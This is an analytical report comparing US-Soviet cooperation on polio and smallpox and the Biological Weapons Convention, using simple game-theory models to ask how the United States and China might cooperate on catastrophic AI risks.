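# Cooperation against an external hazard and mutual restraint of a contested technology

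## Two kinds of danger that rivals can cooperate on

States that compete for power also cooperate, sometimes on the weapons they compete over. The usual examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both worked to eradicate smallpox and signed treaties that capped their nuclear missiles. Today the United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats it as a source of national power. Many researchers fear that AI could also cause a catastrophe neither government wants, through a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a system that its developers can no longer control. People who hope for joint action on those risks often cite the Cold War record as evidence that rivals can manage it.

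Thomas Greminger, executive director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes the argument in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), which first appeared in the South China Morning Post. He writes that states with fundamentally different world views have still found ways to tackle shared threats, such as ozone depletion, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. He argues that seeing the same danger might be enough to get even rival powers talking, and thinks this could still happen between Washington and Beijing. He proposes a light framework of common definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses to extreme AI risks.

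His four precedents differ in what states give up by cooperating. A virus infects people on both sides of a border, and a government gives away no strength by vaccinating its own population or helping its rival to vaccinate. Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that renouncing nuclear weapons, by contrast, has drawbacks for every state, because no government can foresee the threats it will face in the long run. He sets out to explain why most states have renounced them anyway.

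An external hazard is a danger that comes from outside the rivalry, such as a disease, so fighting it doesn't weaken either side against the other. A contested technology is itself a main source of power in the rivalry, as nuclear missiles were. Rivals who want to reduce the danger from a contested technology can try mutual restraint, in which each side gives up or limits something it could use against the other.

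Rivals can also adopt shared safety measures, which make a contested technology less prone to accidents without limiting how much of it either side has. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow installed a direct communication line, which made a war by misunderstanding less likely without removing any missiles from either arsenal. Although the danger came from their own weapons, reducing it required them to give up about as little as fighting a disease would have.

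Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, makes a similar distinction and groups most AI risk with disease, because AI models pass between companies and across borders, whereas a handful of states hold nuclear arsenals in known places and under chains of command. This is a real difference in who has the technology. But every army can still want a technology that spreads easily, so the difference leaves open what a government would lose by limiting its own use.

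Nuclear cooperation has also weakened recently. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers".

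### Barrett's types of public good

Economists treat cooperation against shared dangers as a problem of public goods. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it. Whiteside (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the textbook example of a lighthouse. Its light reaches every ship, so each shipowner has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. A state can tax its shipowners to pay for the lighthouse, but no authority can tax countries in the same way. Barrett therefore argues in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that an international arrangement has to enforce itself, meaning that its members must have an incentive to join and comply.

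In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. Some need only a single best effort. One country with the right rockets could deflect an asteroid for everyone, and would probably do so for its own sake. Others depend on the weakest link. A disease that survives in one country can spread back to the rest, so eradication has to succeed everywhere. Goods of aggregate effort depend on the sum of what all countries do. Protecting the ozone layer is an example, since cutting a tonne of the gases that destroy it does the same good wherever the cut is made. Mutual restraint covers goods that countries supply by not doing something, and Barrett's examples include nuclear non-proliferation. His fifth type, agreement on common standards, more or less enforces itself. In his table, which the research project AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, enforcement is hard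 for aggregate effort and mutual restraint, normally easy for a single best effort, and either easy or hard for weakest-link goods.

Barrett's mutual restraint covers more than arms agreements. Every country might be better off under a complete ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying gases, yet each might prefer that all the others stop while it continues. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the gases out, dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside and, after an amendment in 1990, by paying developing countries the extra cost of complying. Anomaly (2009), another reviewer of the book, thinks Barrett gives treaty design too much of the credit. Chlorofluorocarbons had fairly cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, which partly explains why the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did so much worse. Countries could not have used refrigerants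 against a rival, so the ozone treaty required restraint without giving up any military advantage. For the purposes of this report, it is much closer to cooperation against disease than to limits on missiles.

One technology can also fall under several types at once. AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to a future in which governments build AI far more capable than people. Working out how to make such AI safe looked like a single best effort, which some country would probably attempt in its own interest if there were no race. Stopping governments from capturing the benefits for themselves looked like mutual restraint. More recently, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) used the same framing in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

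### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the contrast between disease and missiles precise. The illustrative numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each side, with A's result first and B's second.

Suppose rivals A and B each decide whether to run a costly campaign against a disease. If both act, they wipe it out. If A acts alone, A bears the cost and the disease comes back across the border, while B has fewer cases for a few years.

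| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A does not act | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to act, acting brings A 4 and staying out brings 2, so A acts. If A expects B to stay out, acting brings 0 and staying out brings 1, so A stays out. B reasons the same way. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both sides acting and neither acting, because in each case neither side gains by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate provided the other does. Neither is tempted to cheat on a partner who cooperates, since cheating brings 2 instead of 4. The only obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will act, and here modest confidence is enough to overcome it. If A puts the chance that B will act at *p*, acting is worth 4*p* and staying out is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so acting is better whenever *p* is above one third.

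Now suppose that A and B each decide whether to build more of a weapon or to hold back.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by building. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because A gains 2 by building if it is certain B will restrain, but only 1 if it is certain B will build.

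Changing the payoffs helps. Suppose inspectors catch a side that breaks an agreement with probability *q*, and being caught reduces its payoff by *F*. Cheating on a partner who restrains is then worth 5 − *qF*, so restraint is better when *qF* is greater than 2. A penalty of 4 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of all cheating, and a penalty of 10 is enough if they catch more than a fifth. Building is still the best response to a rival who builds, so the result is an assurance game, in which trust can help. But the two sides first need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

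Between two great powers, the punishment usually has to come from the injured side. Barrett's example is a treaty under which two countries each cut pollution in a shared lake if and only if the other does. The threat to stop is credible because each would want to stop anyway once the other had. Whether the threat deters cheating also depends on how quickly the other side responds. Suppose the weapons game repeats every year, each side values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's, and a side that discovers cheating builds from then on. The cheat gets 5 a year until discovery and 1 a year afterwards, compared with a steady 3 for keeping the bargain. Cheating then leaves the cheat worse off if the other side responds within six years, and better off if the response takes seven. This assumes the cheat has not used the head start to win outright, which would leave no later round for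 punishment.

Much of the argument over AI is about which payoff table applies. Babic and Wong (2026), writing in Fortune, compare AI competition to a stag hunt, also called the assurance game, in which two hunters can take a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. The comparison seems right for part of their "stag", the joint prevention of mistakes such as escalation by a government that overestimates the threat from the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. That would be false in a single round of the weapons game, so the claim holds only if the payoffs are different or the game repeats.

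The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, takes the opposite view. NIPP (2026) charges that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to the deal. This claim about Chinese intentions is hard to test, but the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on it. A government with no plan to cheat still has reason to fear that the other side will, and its worst outcome is to be the only one showing restraint.

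### Relative gains

Both tables assume that each side cares only about its own result, but rivals also care about each other's. Realists, who see states as competing for security with no authority above them, hold that governments often refuse deals that would benefit them because the rival would benefit more. Joseph Grieco set out this objection to more hopeful theories in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), and Grieco, Powell and Snidal debate it in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*.

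The effect appears when each side subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. If the fraction is half, the payoff from mutual restraint in the weapons game drops from 3 to 1.5 and the payoff from mutual building drops from 1 to 0.5, so an agreement that was worth 2 to each side is now worth 1. The payoff for restraining while the other side builds drops from 0 to −2.5, so the loss from being cheated, compared with building too, rises from 1 to 3. If each side subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual restraint and mutual building are both worth zero, and neither side gains from an agreement.

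Cooperation holds up better in the disease game. When each side subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own, acting together is worth 3 and leaving the work to the other side is worth 2, so both still act. The assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma only when the fraction passes one half. The fraction should be small for a virus, because it represents how far a rival could turn its gains against you. Children saved by a vaccine don't threaten anyone across the border for at least a generation, whereas extra missiles are a threat immediately.

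Duncan Snidal reached a similar but more general result in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but matters much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. The last finding offers little reassurance about AI, because the competition that worries people most has two main players.

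### Four questions for each case

According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, theorists of cooperation held that trade, arms control and the environment may have different strategic structures, and that the structure strongly affects the chances of agreement. If so, a count of past successes is of little use until the cases are sorted by structure. Four questions are enough for most of this sorting.

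1. Where does the danger come from? It may come from nature, from both sides' ordinary industry, or from the weapons they build against each other.
2. What does each side give up? Money, vaccine and scientists' time are one sort of price. Something a general would miss is another.
3. What must each side verify? A country that quietly skips its part of a vaccination campaign mostly hurts itself. A country that quietly builds gains by it, so the other side has to be able to find out, and soon enough to respond.
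4. Does cooperation shift the balance of power? An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security, argues that the closer a race for a powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes, since both sides would then get transformative AI at about the same time and the present balance would hold. That depends on the race being close and on both sides seeing it as close. NIPP thinks China is behind in several critical areas, and counts this among Beijing's reasons for wanting limits.

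## The polio vaccine tested in the Soviet Union

Polio was a natural disease that threatened both superpowers. The virus spreads mainly through contact with faeces. Most infected people notice little, but about one infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, usually in a child. The United States recorded 57,628 cases in 1952. The Soviet Union had between 17,000 and 22,000 cases a year from 1955 to 1958, according to *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova, 2023), which draws on Soviet health ministry files and the letters of the American virologist Albert Sabin.

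In April 1955 the American government licensed the first effective vaccine. Jonas Salk had made it by killing the virus with formalin, and doctors gave it by injection. Sabin, who worked at the University of Cincinnati, wanted to use live virus that he had weakened in the laboratory. Children could swallow this vaccine, and he expected its protection to last longer. Vaccinated children would also shed the weakened virus and immunise people around them. This spread was also dangerous, because the virus might regain its power to paralyse as it passed from child to child.

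Sabin tried the vaccine on a few hundred volunteers, including federal prisoners in Ohio and his wife and daughters, but to prove it he needed millions of people without immunity. The historian Dora Vargha explains in *Sabin Saves the Day* (2018) that he couldn't find them in the United States because millions of American children had already had Salk's vaccine. Sponsors were also wary because, within weeks of the 1955 licence, Salk vaccine from Cutter Laboratories that still contained live virus had paralysed about 200 people.

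### From Cincinnati to Moscow

The Soviet virologists who toured American laboratories in early 1956 came mainly to learn how to make Salk's vaccine. Mikhail Chumakov, who ran a new polio institute in Moscow, led the group with his wife and colleague Marina Voroshilova and Anatoly Smorodintsev of Leningrad. The State Department made them travel by train, and they needed special permission to enter Pittsburgh, where Salk worked, because the city was off limits to Russians. *A Cold War vaccine* (Franklin, 2020) describes how Chumakov and Sabin got along well in Cincinnati, though neither spoke the other's language well. Sabin spent a month in the Soviet Union that June, after the FBI interrogated him twice. Salk was also invited but declined.

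Sabin then asked to send the Soviets his virus strains. The Defense Department warned that the materials and research could help make biological weapons, but the State Department and the FBI let the exchange go ahead. Smorodintsev received the first samples and began testing in 1957 with 67 children. By 1958 he had permission to test 20,000. Many of the early subjects were in orphanages, where the ministry hoped to contain the virus if it turned dangerous.

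Soviet officials had doubts too. At a ministry meeting in August 1958, one neurologist pointed out that American health authorities were hesitant to run such trials on their own people. Smorodintsev and Chumakov took personal responsibility for anything that went wrong. In July a Belfast virologist, George Dick, had written to Sabin about a child in the Leningrad trials who became paralysed. Smorodintsev thought the child had caught polio before arriving at the orphanage, and he told the ministry that the vaccine was safe. Smirnova suspects that officially recognising the case could have ended the trials.

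The health ministry of the Russian republic, the largest in the Union, resisted longest. It had reason to distrust Chumakov, because state inspectors had reported live virus in a batch of Salk vaccine from his institute earlier in 1958. According to his son, whose account appears in Scientific American's *Revealed*, Chumakov bypassed the officials by using a Kremlin telephone reserved for the leadership to ask Anastas Mikoyan, the Politburo member responsible for health. Mikoyan asked whether the vaccine was safe and told him to go ahead.

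### The mass vaccinations of 1959 and 1960

Chumakov's large trial was meant to vaccinate 100,000 people, but in the first four months health workers gave the vaccine to more than 500,000 in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan. Most people took it in a sweet. In *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961), Chumakov and colleagues put the total at about 15.2 million people in 1959 and 77.5 million in 1960, mostly between the ages of two months and 20 years.

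They found that polio fell sharply where people had taken the live vaccine, and that the usual summer and autumn rise did not come. In regions that used Salk's vaccine between 1958 and 1960, epidemics continued much as before. *History of Development of the Live Poliomyelitis Vaccine from Sabin Attenuated Strains in 1959* (Lashkevich, 2013), a review from Chumakov's old institute, reports that the three Baltic republics had been having about 1,000 cases a year but had fewer than 20 in the third quarter of 1959, when polio would normally have been near its peak. Elsewhere, cases fell to between a third and a fifth of their earlier level.

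This evidence was weaker than the American evidence for Salk's vaccine, which came from a placebo-controlled trial of more than a million children in which neither doctors nor parents knew who got the vaccine. Chumakov's teams gave nobody a placebo because, he said, their only aim was to wipe out polio. Without a control group, a fall in cases might be due to chance, since polio numbers vary a good deal on their own. In the United States, they ranged from 28,500 to 57,200 cases a year between 1950 and 1955. But chance can't plausibly explain the Baltic figures, and the comparison with regions that used Salk's vaccine makes it an unlikely explanation for the rest.

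The claim of perfect safety was less sound. Lashkevich repeats the Soviet finding that, of the 13.5 million people vaccinated in the second half of 1959, none developed paralysis from the vaccine within a month. Researchers later established that weakened poliovirus does occasionally paralyse, and Smirnova cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 cases per million uses. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused roughly 20 to 47 cases among 13.5 million people. Earlier infection or Salk's vaccine must have protected some people, but zero cases is still hard to believe. Doctors at the time blamed such cases on other viruses, and a few dozen would have been easy to miss among thousands of natural ones. They would also have been far fewer than the cases the vaccine prevented.

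### An American checks the Soviet figures

Soviet scientists presented good results at a conference in Washington in June 1959, but many Americans didn't believe them. Sabin complained that the usual reaction, seldom expressed in public, was that you couldn't trust anything those people did. Some Soviets were suspicious too. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician whom his government sent to Moscow to assess the vaccine, met Soviet virologists who thought it must be dangerous because the Americans would not try it on their own society. Some suspected a plot to kill millions of Soviet children. Boda's delegation recommended the vaccine anyway and kept quiet about the controversy.

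John Paul, a polio expert at Yale, suggested to both the WHO and Chumakov that his colleague Dorothy Horstmann should go and assess the trials. The WHO sent her, and in the autumn of 1959 she spent six weeks in the Soviet Union, visiting Moscow, Leningrad, Tashkent and Riga. She also went to Poland and Czechoslovakia. She judged the laboratories good and the vaccine safe, and saw no reason to doubt how Soviet doctors counted polio cases. She was more careful about effectiveness because many of the children had already had Salk's vaccine and little time had passed. She wrote only that the vaccine being tested "may have played a significant role" in the decline.

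Horstmann argued that the data could be trusted partly because a centralised health service, organised almost like an army, could track cases across a whole republic. Vargha notes that this turned a Western stereotype of communist states into a reason for believing them. This is a fair argument for the health service's competence, but it doesn't address honesty, since a state that can track every case can still choose what to publish. Horstmann's visits to the sites were better evidence of honesty.

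Scientists could also check the vaccine itself. When Smorodintsev claimed that putting the vaccine in sweets would weaken it, Chumakov sent samples to Sabin and to the National Institutes of Health in the United States, and both confirmed its potency. At a second Washington conference in 1960, an American scientist again questioned the Soviet data. A Soviet delegate answered that his countrymen loved their children as much as anyone, and the delegation received a standing ovation. Later that year, a WHO committee with members from East and West mostly supported using live vaccines in national programmes.

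The Soviet tests influenced American licensing, but slowly. Horstmann wrote in 1991 that her favourable assessment revived interest in the oral vaccine and opened the way to a large American field trial. In April 1960 about 200,000 people, mostly young children, took it in and around Cincinnati. The Surgeon General approved its manufacture that August, but the full licence came only in 1962. American officials took more than three years to license Sabin's vaccine, after licensing Salk's in two hours. Some of the caution came from memories of the Cutter accident and from already having a vaccine that worked reasonably well.

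### What each side gave up

The two countries exchanged very little of military value. Sabin's strains were weakened versions of a virus that any Soviet hospital could have collected, in its dangerous form, from its own patients. The Defense Department had better reason to worry about technique. Lashkevich says that learning to make Salk's vaccine in 1956 brought all of Soviet virology up to modern standards in growing viruses in cell cultures, a skill that would also be useful in a weapons laboratory. But American researchers had shown how to grow poliovirus that way in 1949, so the visitors of 1956 probably saved time more than they learned anything secret.

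Polio was also easier to cooperate on than the disease in the assurance game, because a country that acted alone still benefited. A Soviet child who had swallowed the vaccine was protected whether or not American children were vaccinated. Neither government had to rely on what the other did later, and if Washington had broken off contact in 1959, Chumakov could have carried on with the strains he had. The arrangement was closer to a trade than to a pact, since Sabin needed people who hadn't been vaccinated and Chumakov needed something cheaper than Salk's vaccine. Soviet supporters of the live vaccine calculated that three doses cost 10 kopecks, compared with 4 roubles for Salk's.

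The Soviet results were easy to check. A false report would have harmed Soviet children first, and the Americans could run their own trial before licensing a vaccine, as they did in Cincinnati. Horstmann's hosts lost nothing by showing her a clinic in Riga, whereas a foreign inspector at a missile plant would learn much that her hosts wanted to hide.

### The common enemy and the contest for credit

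At a 1960 polio conference in Copenhagen, Basil O'Connor, president of the American foundation that had paid for much of Salk's and Sabin's research, spoke of a triumph over a "common enemy" and said that in the search for cures "there is no cold war". Vargha's essay *There is no Cold War* (2019), which takes its title from this speech, describes a network of virologists who shared strains, data and drafts across the Iron Curtain. But it also shows that the Cold War shaped how governments judged the results and which vaccines they chose.

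The quarrel between the two vaccines was at least as bitter inside the United States as across the Iron Curtain. Time's *Polio Imbroglio* reported that O'Connor did not want an American public health committee even to discuss Sabin's vaccine, arguing that nobody knew when it would be ready and that parents might skip Salk's injections while they waited. When another member contrasted the slow American pace with the Soviet drive, Sabin snapped that the country simply needed leadership.

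Both governments wanted credit for the vaccine. In June 1959 the Soviet newspaper Izvestia named Smorodintsev as its creator and blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of trials in America. Sabin cabled Chumakov to demand a correction, and the Soviet news agency carried one within days. Eight years later a Soviet booklet on public health left Sabin out again. The U.S. government epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir told Congress in 1961 that all the questions about the vaccine "were started and worked on in this country".

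The vaccine also became part of the debate over social systems. Hungary began vaccinating nationwide in December 1959, a little over three years after its uprising, and in 1966 officials there were still citing the results as proof that socialism looked after people better. *Die Impfaktion gegen Poliomyelitis in der DDR im Jahr 1960* (Wanke and Bruns, 2022) reports that East Germany became the first of the two German states to use the vaccine, in 1960. But the choice of vaccine didn't always follow bloc lines. Poland gave more than 7 million children a competing live vaccine by another American, Hilary Koprowski, and went back to Salk's in 1961 after cases rose.

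Governments were therefore competing for relative gains in the polio case, in the form of prestige, but this mostly pushed them towards more vaccination. A state that wanted to look better than its rival had to protect more children or send more doses abroad. The Soviet Union sent doses abroad by the million while American officials were still deliberating. Smirnova thinks that even the feud between Chumakov and Smorodintsev, whose institutes competed for whole republics to vaccinate, sped up the campaign. The contest between the blocs mainly harmed trust, since each attempt to leave out Sabin's role made further joint work a little harder.

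Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, presented the record of joint science as a way to ease tensions over Ukraine, Syria and cyberattacks. In *Role of My Cooperation with Soviet Scientists in the Elimination of Polio* (1987), written three decades after his first trip to Moscow, Sabin hoped that a joint campaign against poverty might break the "justifiable, mutual distrust" between the two countries, which he described as still preparing for war. The vaccine work had not ended their hostility, and the Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, the same year his vaccine got its full American licence.

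Rivals did not always cooperate, even when the stakes were this low. Vargha recounts in *The Socialist World in Global Polio Eradication* that an exchange between American and Soviet cancer researchers, less than a decade before Chumakov's visit, ended in a show trial and a patriotic campaign in the Soviet Union. Cancer research had no more to do with the arms race than polio did, but Stalin's government treated the contact itself as the offence. By 1956, with polio cases rising, his successors were sending their virologists abroad.

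## Smallpox as a disease and as a weapon

A country could protect its own children from polio whatever its rivals did, but it could not stop vaccinating against smallpox until every other country was free of the disease. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox from circulating at home by 1936, yet in the 1950s it still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year and had to keep vaccinating. The United States was in much the same position. From 1967 the two governments supplied a large part of what was needed to eradicate smallpox, which is still the only human disease that people have eradicated. During the same years Soviet scientists were preparing the virus as a weapon, and from 1975 that work broke a treaty Moscow had helped to negotiate.

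Smallpox spread from person to person through the air. The common form killed about a third of the people who caught it, scarred most of the survivors and blinded some. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) cites an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as in all the century's wars. But the disease was unusually easy to fight. No animal carried it, the rash made cases easy to recognise, and survivors were immune for life. Most patients were already in bed by the time they could infect anyone. By the 1950s manufacturers could freeze-dry the vaccine, which then survived more than a month of tropical heat.

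### Zhdanov's proposal

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, went to Minneapolis for the annual meeting of the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO. The Soviet bloc had walked out of the WHO ten years earlier, and his was the first Soviet delegation to attend the assembly. He called on the WHO to eradicate smallpox worldwide. To suit the American setting, he began by citing a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner, the English doctor who introduced vaccination, that future nations would know the disease only from history.

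Zhdanov argued mainly that eradication would save money. Every country had to vaccinate for as long as any country had smallpox, and air travel was adding to the burden, so one campaign would cost less than protecting each population forever. He proposed five years of compulsory vaccination in the affected countries and thought the disease would be gone within ten years. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine to start. According to *Development of the Global Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, he thought smallpox was much easier to eradicate than any other infectious disease, and cited his own large and varied country as proof.

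*Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Soviets also wanted to show off a domestic success and push back against American influence in the WHO. The assembly approved the plan, partly because delegates were glad to have the Soviet Union back. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) found more bargaining than this suggests. Soviet officials had shared a draft with the WHO's staff in March, and they admitted to the other delegations that they could not keep imported cases out. Australia and Switzerland worried about the cost, and Ireland and New Zealand wanted the WHO to study the plan before going further.

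### The slow years

Smallpox eradication received little money for some years. The WHO was busy with a campaign to eradicate malaria, which had strong American backing and would cost more than $2.5 billion before it failed. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* reports that vaccinating the 977 million people in affected areas would have cost about $98 million, at 10 cents each, while actual spending in the early 1960s was about $0.5 million a year. For several years, WHO headquarters had only two full-time smallpox staff, a medical officer and a secretary. Nobody knew how much smallpox there was, because governments reported perhaps one case in a hundred.

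Historians disagree about how much this mattered. D. A. Henderson, the American who later ran the programme, thought it had struggled until the United States stepped in. Bhattacharya and Campani object that most of the early money came from national and regional budgets, which histories written from the WHO's perspective in Geneva tend to miss. Peru and Venezuela had eliminated the disease in the 1950s, India launched a national campaign in 1962, and trials in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) led to another. The case counts are too poor to settle the argument, but the number of countries where smallpox was endemic (circulating continuously) seems to have fallen from 59 in 1959 to 31 in 1967. This suggests that the programme made substantial progress in its early years, although the hardest countries remained.

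American support for smallpox eradication began with a plan by aid officials to give West African children an American measles vaccine. They asked Henderson's employer, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), to run the work. In the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), Henderson recalls thinking this was a bad idea because the measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, far more than these countries could pay once the Americans left, while smallpox vaccine cost a cent or two. His team proposed covering both diseases in 18 countries for $35 million over five years, although the aid agency had expected to spend $7 million. To their surprise, President Lyndon Johnson accepted the whole plan in 1965. He was looking for a contribution to the United Nations' International Cooperation Year, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's image abroad.

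In 1966 the assembly debated a ten-year global programme for three days, although it usually agreed such things quickly and by acclamation. Britain wanted to cap the budget at $1 million. The proposal for $2.4 million a year needed 58 votes and got 60.

### The campaign from 1967

When the intensified programme began in January 1967, smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. Henderson moved to Geneva to lead it with a headquarters staff of about ten. Soviet leaders objected to having an American in charge, but later told him they had checked his background and trusted him.

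The first problem was the quality of the vaccine. Henderson arranged for laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada to test the vaccine countries were using, and perhaps 80 percent or more of it was seriously substandard. Some Soviet doses were also ineffective, and he settled the matter quietly with his counterparts in Moscow. By 1973 all the vaccine met the standard. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

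Mass vaccination also kept missing people. In India, some districts reached 90 percent coverage while outbreaks continued in slums and remote villages. Vaccinators with quotas to fill vaccinated schoolchildren repeatedly and never reached the children who weren't in school. The programme therefore switched to searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them. India sent out 130,000 health workers to search village by village and eventually house by house, and found its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

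By 1973 only India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia still had endemic smallpox. Refugees had carried the disease back into Bangladesh around the time of its war of independence. Other refugees later carried it from Ethiopia into Somalia, where officials hid cases until they became epidemics. The last natural infection was detected in the Somali town of Merka on 26 October 1977. After two more years of searching, an international commission certified in December 1979 that smallpox was gone, and the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in May 1980.

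The Soviet Union gave most of the vaccine. CSIS counts 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017), by two virologists at the Russian institute that now stores the virus, puts the total above 1.5 billion, in 45 countries. In 1967 the Soviet Union sent more than 75 million doses directly to other governments, mainly Afghanistan, India and Burma. The United States gave about $32 million and more than 100 technical staff, and paid for nearly all the outside help in western and central Africa. Donors spent about $98 million in total, and the affected countries about $200 million.

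These sums were small compared with the benefits. CSIS says Americans were spending $15 to $20 million a year to keep smallpox under control at home, so even on that estimate the American contribution paid for itself in about two years. The Center for Global Development gives a much higher figure of $92.8 million for 1968, presumably because it counts more kinds of costs. It adds that nine Americans died from the vaccine that year.

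### Why the last country matters most

Barrett, who classes eradication as a weakest-link good, worked out in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) when each country would want to do its part. The model starts from R₀, the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each patient infects only (1 − *p*)R₀ others. The disease dies out once that number falls below one, which happens when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, with an R₀ of about 6, the threshold is 83 percent. An R₀ of 5 would make it 80 percent, the coverage the WHO thought sufficient for smallpox in 1959. The formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly, which is why 90 percent coverage could still fail in India.

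A country that passes the threshold while its neighbours do not gains little, because the disease can return from abroad. Peru was free of endemic smallpox by 1955, but it had to restart mass vaccination in 1964 after cases came in from Brazil. If every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one can pass the threshold and stop vaccinating for good. Under certain conditions, the model has two stable outcomes. Either every country controls the disease and keeps vaccinating, or every country eliminates it. Each country does best to eliminate the disease if the others do, which makes this an assurance game with many players. In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, a 2016 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Barrett argued more generally that states find it hard to cooperate voluntarily or to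 enforce agreements, but fairly easy to coordinate once each wants to do what the others are doing.

His 2003 paper also shows when coordination is not enough. Suppose smallpox costs the last affected country $2 million a year in illness and vaccination, and eliminating the disease there would cost it $60 million. If the country discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a permanent saving of $2 million a year is worth $40 million today, so it will not eliminate the disease, even if the rest of the world would save a billion dollars a year. Success elsewhere gives the country even less reason to vaccinate its own people, because fewer cases come in from abroad.

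Ethiopia and Somalia came close to this. The strain there was the mild one, which killed fewer than two in a hundred of those infected, and both governments had more urgent worries. The solution is for everyone else to pay for eradication in the last country, and donors did send money and staff, though reluctantly. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, quotes a memo Henderson wrote in February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, saying he had no money to continue there beyond April or May.

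*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) argues that neither the work nor the financing should have been vulnerable to free riding, yet the campaign very nearly failed, which is awkward for the theory. The paper puts the benefits at more than 400 times the costs, while an earlier paper by Barrett put them at about 90 times. The difference may be only in the accounting. The Center for Global Development estimates that smallpox cost the world $1.35 billion a year in the late 1960s. Saving that amount every year is worth $27 billion at a 5 percent discount rate, or about 90 times the $298 million that donors and affected countries spent. Counting only the donors' $98 million and discounting at 3 percent gives a ratio of about 460. The return was very high on either figure, but governments still hesitated. The failure to eradicate malaria had made them doubt that eradication was possible,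 and each could hope that another would pay.

Little of this hesitation came from the Cold War, and the rivalry probably helped the campaign. The American and Soviet governments both wanted influence in the newly independent countries, and smallpox vaccine was a cheap way to get it. The WHO let each take credit without conceding it to the other. Manela thinks the campaign was arguably the most successful collaboration between the superpowers during the Cold War.

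### A ban without inspectors

While the campaign was under way, the same two governments were negotiating over biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. His advisers saw little use for such weapons in a country that already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

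The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It did not create an inspectorate or require governments to declare their laboratories. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States did not press hard for them, partly because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

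In the weapons game described earlier, a government does better by holding back only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what it would gain by cheating. The convention left the chance of detection close to zero, so it could hold only between governments that did not much want the weapons anyway. That was roughly true of the United States after 1969 but not of the Soviet Union.

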